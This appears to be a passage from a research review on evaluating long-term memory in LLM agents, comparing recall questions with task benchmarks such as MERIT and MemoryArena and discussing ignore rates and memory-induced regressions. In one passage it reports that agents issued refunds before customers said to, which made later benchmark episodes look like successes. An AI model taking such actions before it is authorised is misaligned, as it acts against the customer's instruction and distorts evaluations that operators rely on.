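Accuracy was lower in task form than in probe form across the memory systems and scenarios tested. With search-based memories, the gap appeared in the earliest sessions, and in most systems it grew as the history got longer. Most of this extra loss happened in retrieval, because the reader had to choose its own search query. For example, a reader working on a task about snacks might search for "snacks" when "current nutritionist" would be a good query. Memories that go into the prompt whole more often still contained the nutritionist's name, but the reader failed to use it in the task.

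Most of the wrong replies were drafts that looked complete but contained a placeholder, left the name out or used a competing name. Only a minority asked the user for the missing information. An evaluator should count these errors separately because they aren't equally harmful. A user will probably spot "[name]" before sending the email, but may not notice that the draft names another person's nutritionist.

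Zhu and colleagues conclude that question scores are roughly an upper limit on how reliable a deployed agent will be. Their check shows that a reader includes the name when it has the evidence, but it doesn't show that a draft without the name is useless, so some of the gap may come from emails a user would have happily sent.

### Scoring what the agent did

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) scores actions instead of text. Its benchmark, MERIT, has tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, arranged in series of four to six episodes. In one episode, a customer and the agent might agree on a partial refund, but the customer tells the agent not to issue it yet. In the hardest series, a later episode changes the amount. The final request is to issue the refund, but it doesn't state the amount.

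A program then checks the database for the right refund. The agent gets credit only if the database became correct during that episode. Mishra and Mishra added this rule after agents issued refunds too early, which made later episodes look like successes. Another check confirms that the refund amount doesn't appear in the final request or the starting database.

The table shows the share of tasks with a changed fact that agents completed. Each range covers three models and three domains.

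| Memory | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% |
| Embedding search over past episodes | 30% | 95% |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 70% | 100% |
| Summary rewritten after each episode | 80% | 100% |
| Full history | 100% | 100% |

AgingBench's stale rates show a similar pattern, so direct questions about changed facts seem to predict which designs will do poorly on tasks. But MERIT's summaries cover only six episodes, which leaves little chance for information to be lost, and their good results may not hold over histories as long as AgingBench's.

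The results for embedding search also varied widely with the random seed. In customer support, the same model and memory scored 45, 90 and 75 percent with three different seeds.

### What "ignored" means

Mishra and Mishra report that agents failed to act on the right value in 45 to 53 percent of the cases where they had it in view. Their Ignore Rate is

$$\text{Ignore Rate} = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{used}}}{N_{\text{present}}}$$

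Here $N_{\text{present}}$ is the number of memory-dependent episodes in which the retrieved text contained every value the task needed, and $N_{\text{used}}$ is the number of those episodes in which every needed value also appeared in the agent's actions.

The 45 and 53 percent figures come from two versions of one kind of memory, both tested with gpt-4.1-mini on changed facts. In the version with embedding search, the value was present in 55 episodes, and the agent did not use it in 25 of them (45 percent). The 53 percent is for an earlier version that searched by shared words. With only 55 episodes, the margin of error is at least 13 points either way, so the difference between the versions could be due to chance.

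"Ignored" is also a strong word. The old value often appeared beside the new one with no date, so the agent may have looked at both and picked the wrong one. AgingBench measures this revision failure with questions.

Some of the cases weren't failures. A person checked 100 of the program's verdicts and disagreed with seven, each time because the agent had used the value in a different format. The reported agreement statistics imply that the program marked about 14 of the 100 as ignored and that the person agreed with only about half of those. The same statistics would also fit a sample in which the agent ignored nearly everything, but the overall results make that unlikely. If half of the 25 ignored values were also false alarms, the rate would fall from 45 to about 23 percent. The sample wasn't limited to these 25 cases, so the lower figure is only a reason to treat 45 percent as an upper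 limit.

*Know It, Act on It* measures something similar with a pair of tests for each user preference. One test asks the agent what the preference is, and the other gives the agent a task that depends on it. The utilization rate is the share of correctly recalled preferences that the agent also acts on. In tests of 16 memory systems, this rate varied comparatively little with whether the user had stated the preference outright, mentioned it in passing or only implied it.

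The two rates have different denominators. The utilization rate's denominator includes any preference the agent can state when asked, even if its search never finds that preference during the task. The Ignore Rate's includes only values that were in the agent's context. An evaluator should therefore not compare one benchmark's utilization rate with another's Ignore Rate.

An agent can also have a good reason not to act. With the full history, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 75 percent of the changed-refund tasks, while the three main models completed all of them. It quoted the right amount but then asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only record of the change was its own messages repeating what the customer had said. A company would arguably want this caution. Mishra and Mishra recommend comparing each model's memory results with its own full-history result, so that caution is not mistaken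 for forgetting.

### Tasks that memory makes worse

A recall probe can't show that memory did harm, because an agent without memory would fail it anyway. To see harm, an evaluator needs tasks that the agent can do without memory.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi et al., 2026) studied memories that store lessons from past tasks. Without memory, the agent completed a household task that involved looking at a vase under a desk lamp. With memory, it stopped too early because it followed a stored rule that the task was finished once the object was beside the lit lamp. The agent has to be holding the vase, which was already evident in the run the rule was drawn from.

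They collected 355 failures of this kind, from five memory methods, on tasks the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one and looked for where the two diverged.

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The stored item was wrong | 70 |
| The item was sound but didn't apply to this task | 41 |
| The agent misused a sound item | 45 |
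| The agent followed a sound item but missed a better one | 28 |
| No link to memory | 171 |

The first four causes add up to 184 failures, or 52 percent of the failures on tasks the agent could reliably do. The labels depend on a model's reading of the agent's stated reasoning, so they are weaker evidence than rerunning each task with the suspect item removed.

Average accuracy can hide this damage. Lee, Choi and colleagues therefore report two rates:

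$$\text{Gain} = \Pr(M=1 \mid B=0), \qquad \text{Regression} = \Pr(M=0 \mid B=1)$$

Without memory, the agent succeeded in most of its runs on 125 of 200 Minecraft crafting tasks. With a memory method called ExpeL, it solved an average of 16 of the other 75 tasks but failed 16 of the 125. Its overall accuracy stayed the same, even though it failed tasks it could usually do without memory.

Some of those changes would have happened without any memory. When the researchers reran the agent with no memory, it failed 9.7 percent of the tasks it had usually solved. The no-memory comparison therefore needs several runs, and only Regression above the rerun rate is evidence of harm. Their own system, which links each lesson to the run it came from, had a Regression of 4.5 percent, compared with 6.5 percent for the same lessons without the links.

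These memories contained lessons about how to do tasks, so the 52 percent may not apply to facts about a user. But the same comparison is easy to build for user facts. For example, a user asks for a dinner menu for a guest and lists everything the guest can't eat, so the agent needs nothing from memory. Suppose its memory still contains a dairy restriction that the user lifted months ago. If the agent leaves out dairy when it runs with memory and includes dairy when it runs without it, the memory probably caused the mistake.

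### Do good question scores carry over to dependent tasks?

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 701 tasks whose later steps depend on earlier ones, averaging about seven steps each. In one task, the agent buys a television, then a compact soundbar, then a wall mount. According to the instructions, a compact soundbar needs an articulating mount. An agent that searched its records by matching words didn't find the record of which soundbar it had bought, and chose a low-profile mount that didn't fit.

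He et al. report that agents with nearly perfect scores on benchmarks like LoCoMo do poorly in their tests. With GPT-5-mini as the agent, the average success rate was between 12 and 20 percent for every kind of memory. No agent fully completed any of the group travel plans.

Better memory would fix only some of these failures. When the researchers gave agents the correct results of earlier steps and a short summary of how to reach them, success rose only a little:

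| Task | Full history | With near-perfect memory added |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 1% | 3% |
| Group travel | 0% | 5% |
| Web search | 6% | 11% |
| Mathematics | 26% | 42% |

The low scores are therefore mostly due to the tasks being too hard for these agents. A high LoCoMo score doesn't guarantee success at such tasks, but it may still rank memory systems correctly. To find out, an evaluator would have to run the same memory systems with the same agent on both benchmarks and compare the rankings.

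Very hard tasks are also poor for comparing kinds of memory. In *Harness the Memory* (2026), an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B attempted MemoryArena's travel tasks with several kinds of memory. It scored between 2.6 and 4.0 percent with every kind, even with partial credit. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent still completed no task in full with any setup, but partial credit showed a difference. The agent met 89 percent of the travellers' requirements with the full history and 12 percent with a graph version of Mem0. These models are no longer the strongest available, so newer agents would probably complete more of the tasks.

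One result does agree with the question probes. On steps that needed an exact earlier detail, such as a time slot or an intermediate result, agents that searched their records held up better than agents that relied on heavily condensed memory, as AgingBench's compression losses would suggest.

### Questions or tasks?

The main argument for direct questions is that they isolate memory. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) points out that an agent must recover a fact before it can do any task that depends on it, so a question tests an ability that many tasks require. A wrong answer to a simple question is also easier to diagnose than a failed task, because tasks can fail for reasons unrelated to memory, as *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* showed.

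Probe questions would be enough to predict task performance if agents used a constant share of what they recall. In MERIT's tasks, the share of available values that agents used varied widely with the kind of memory and the number of facts to combine, so recall alone wouldn't have predicted success. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) found something close to a constant share with FLAN-T5-large, a small, older model. When the needed fact reached the model, it answered 71 to 75 percent of questions correctly, whatever the memory setup. But that experiment tested the model only on questions.

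Tasks can be cheap to run and score. Mishra and Mishra spent $42.57 on 23,440 episodes, or about 0.2 cents each, because a program checks the database. Writing good tasks can cost much more. Each mathematics or physics task in He et al. took eight to ten hours of expert work.

A sensible compromise is to use direct questions for the aging curve and test a sample of the same facts through tasks at the first and last checkpoints. *DolphinBench* gives a good rule for choosing those tasks: an agent with perfect memory should succeed and an agent without memory should fail. The evaluator should also add a separate group of tasks that need no memory, to check whether memory harms performance on them. If question scores and task scores fall together, the cheaper questions are probably a good guide to that agent's task performance. If only the task scores fall, the agent can still recall the facts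 when asked directly but is getting worse at finding or using them without being asked.

### How close is a generated history to real use?

The two examples from real use described earlier, Summer Yue's deleted emails and the coding sessions that Salle and colleagues examined, show that agents lose information that matters, but neither follows one person's memory over months. Zhu and colleagues leave checking their results against records from deployed agents to future work. They chose generated histories partly because real records mix memory failures with everything else that changes over time.

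Some features of AgingBench's histories probably make memory look worse than it would be in real use, and others make it look better.

| In the generated history | In real use | Likely effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| The user states a fact once and never returns to it | People repeat what matters to them | Overstates loss |
| Some attributes change every other session | Most change far less often | Overstates outdated answers from memories that keep every version |
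| Each fact has 12 similar ones about other people | The number varies, and many facts have none | Overstates confusion |
| The user announces every change | People often leave a change implied | Understates outdated answers |
| The assistant's replies are written in advance | The agent's own mistakes can enter its memory, and users correct some of them | Could go either way |

The last difference may matter most, because changing the number of rivals or versions can't remove it. Suppose the agent drafts an email to the wrong nutritionist in session 20. A real user might correct the mistake, which would refresh the right name, or might not notice, and the wrong name could end up in the store. Neither can happen in AgingBench. MemoryArena's agents carry their own results forward, including mistakes, but only over a handful of steps.

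An operator can partly close this gap by running test accounts on the live product for several months. Staff would mention a few known facts in ordinary conversations, change some of them, and later request tasks that depend on them. Counting how often real users correct the agent would take less work, but it would miss errors that users don't notice, including many in drafts that look complete.
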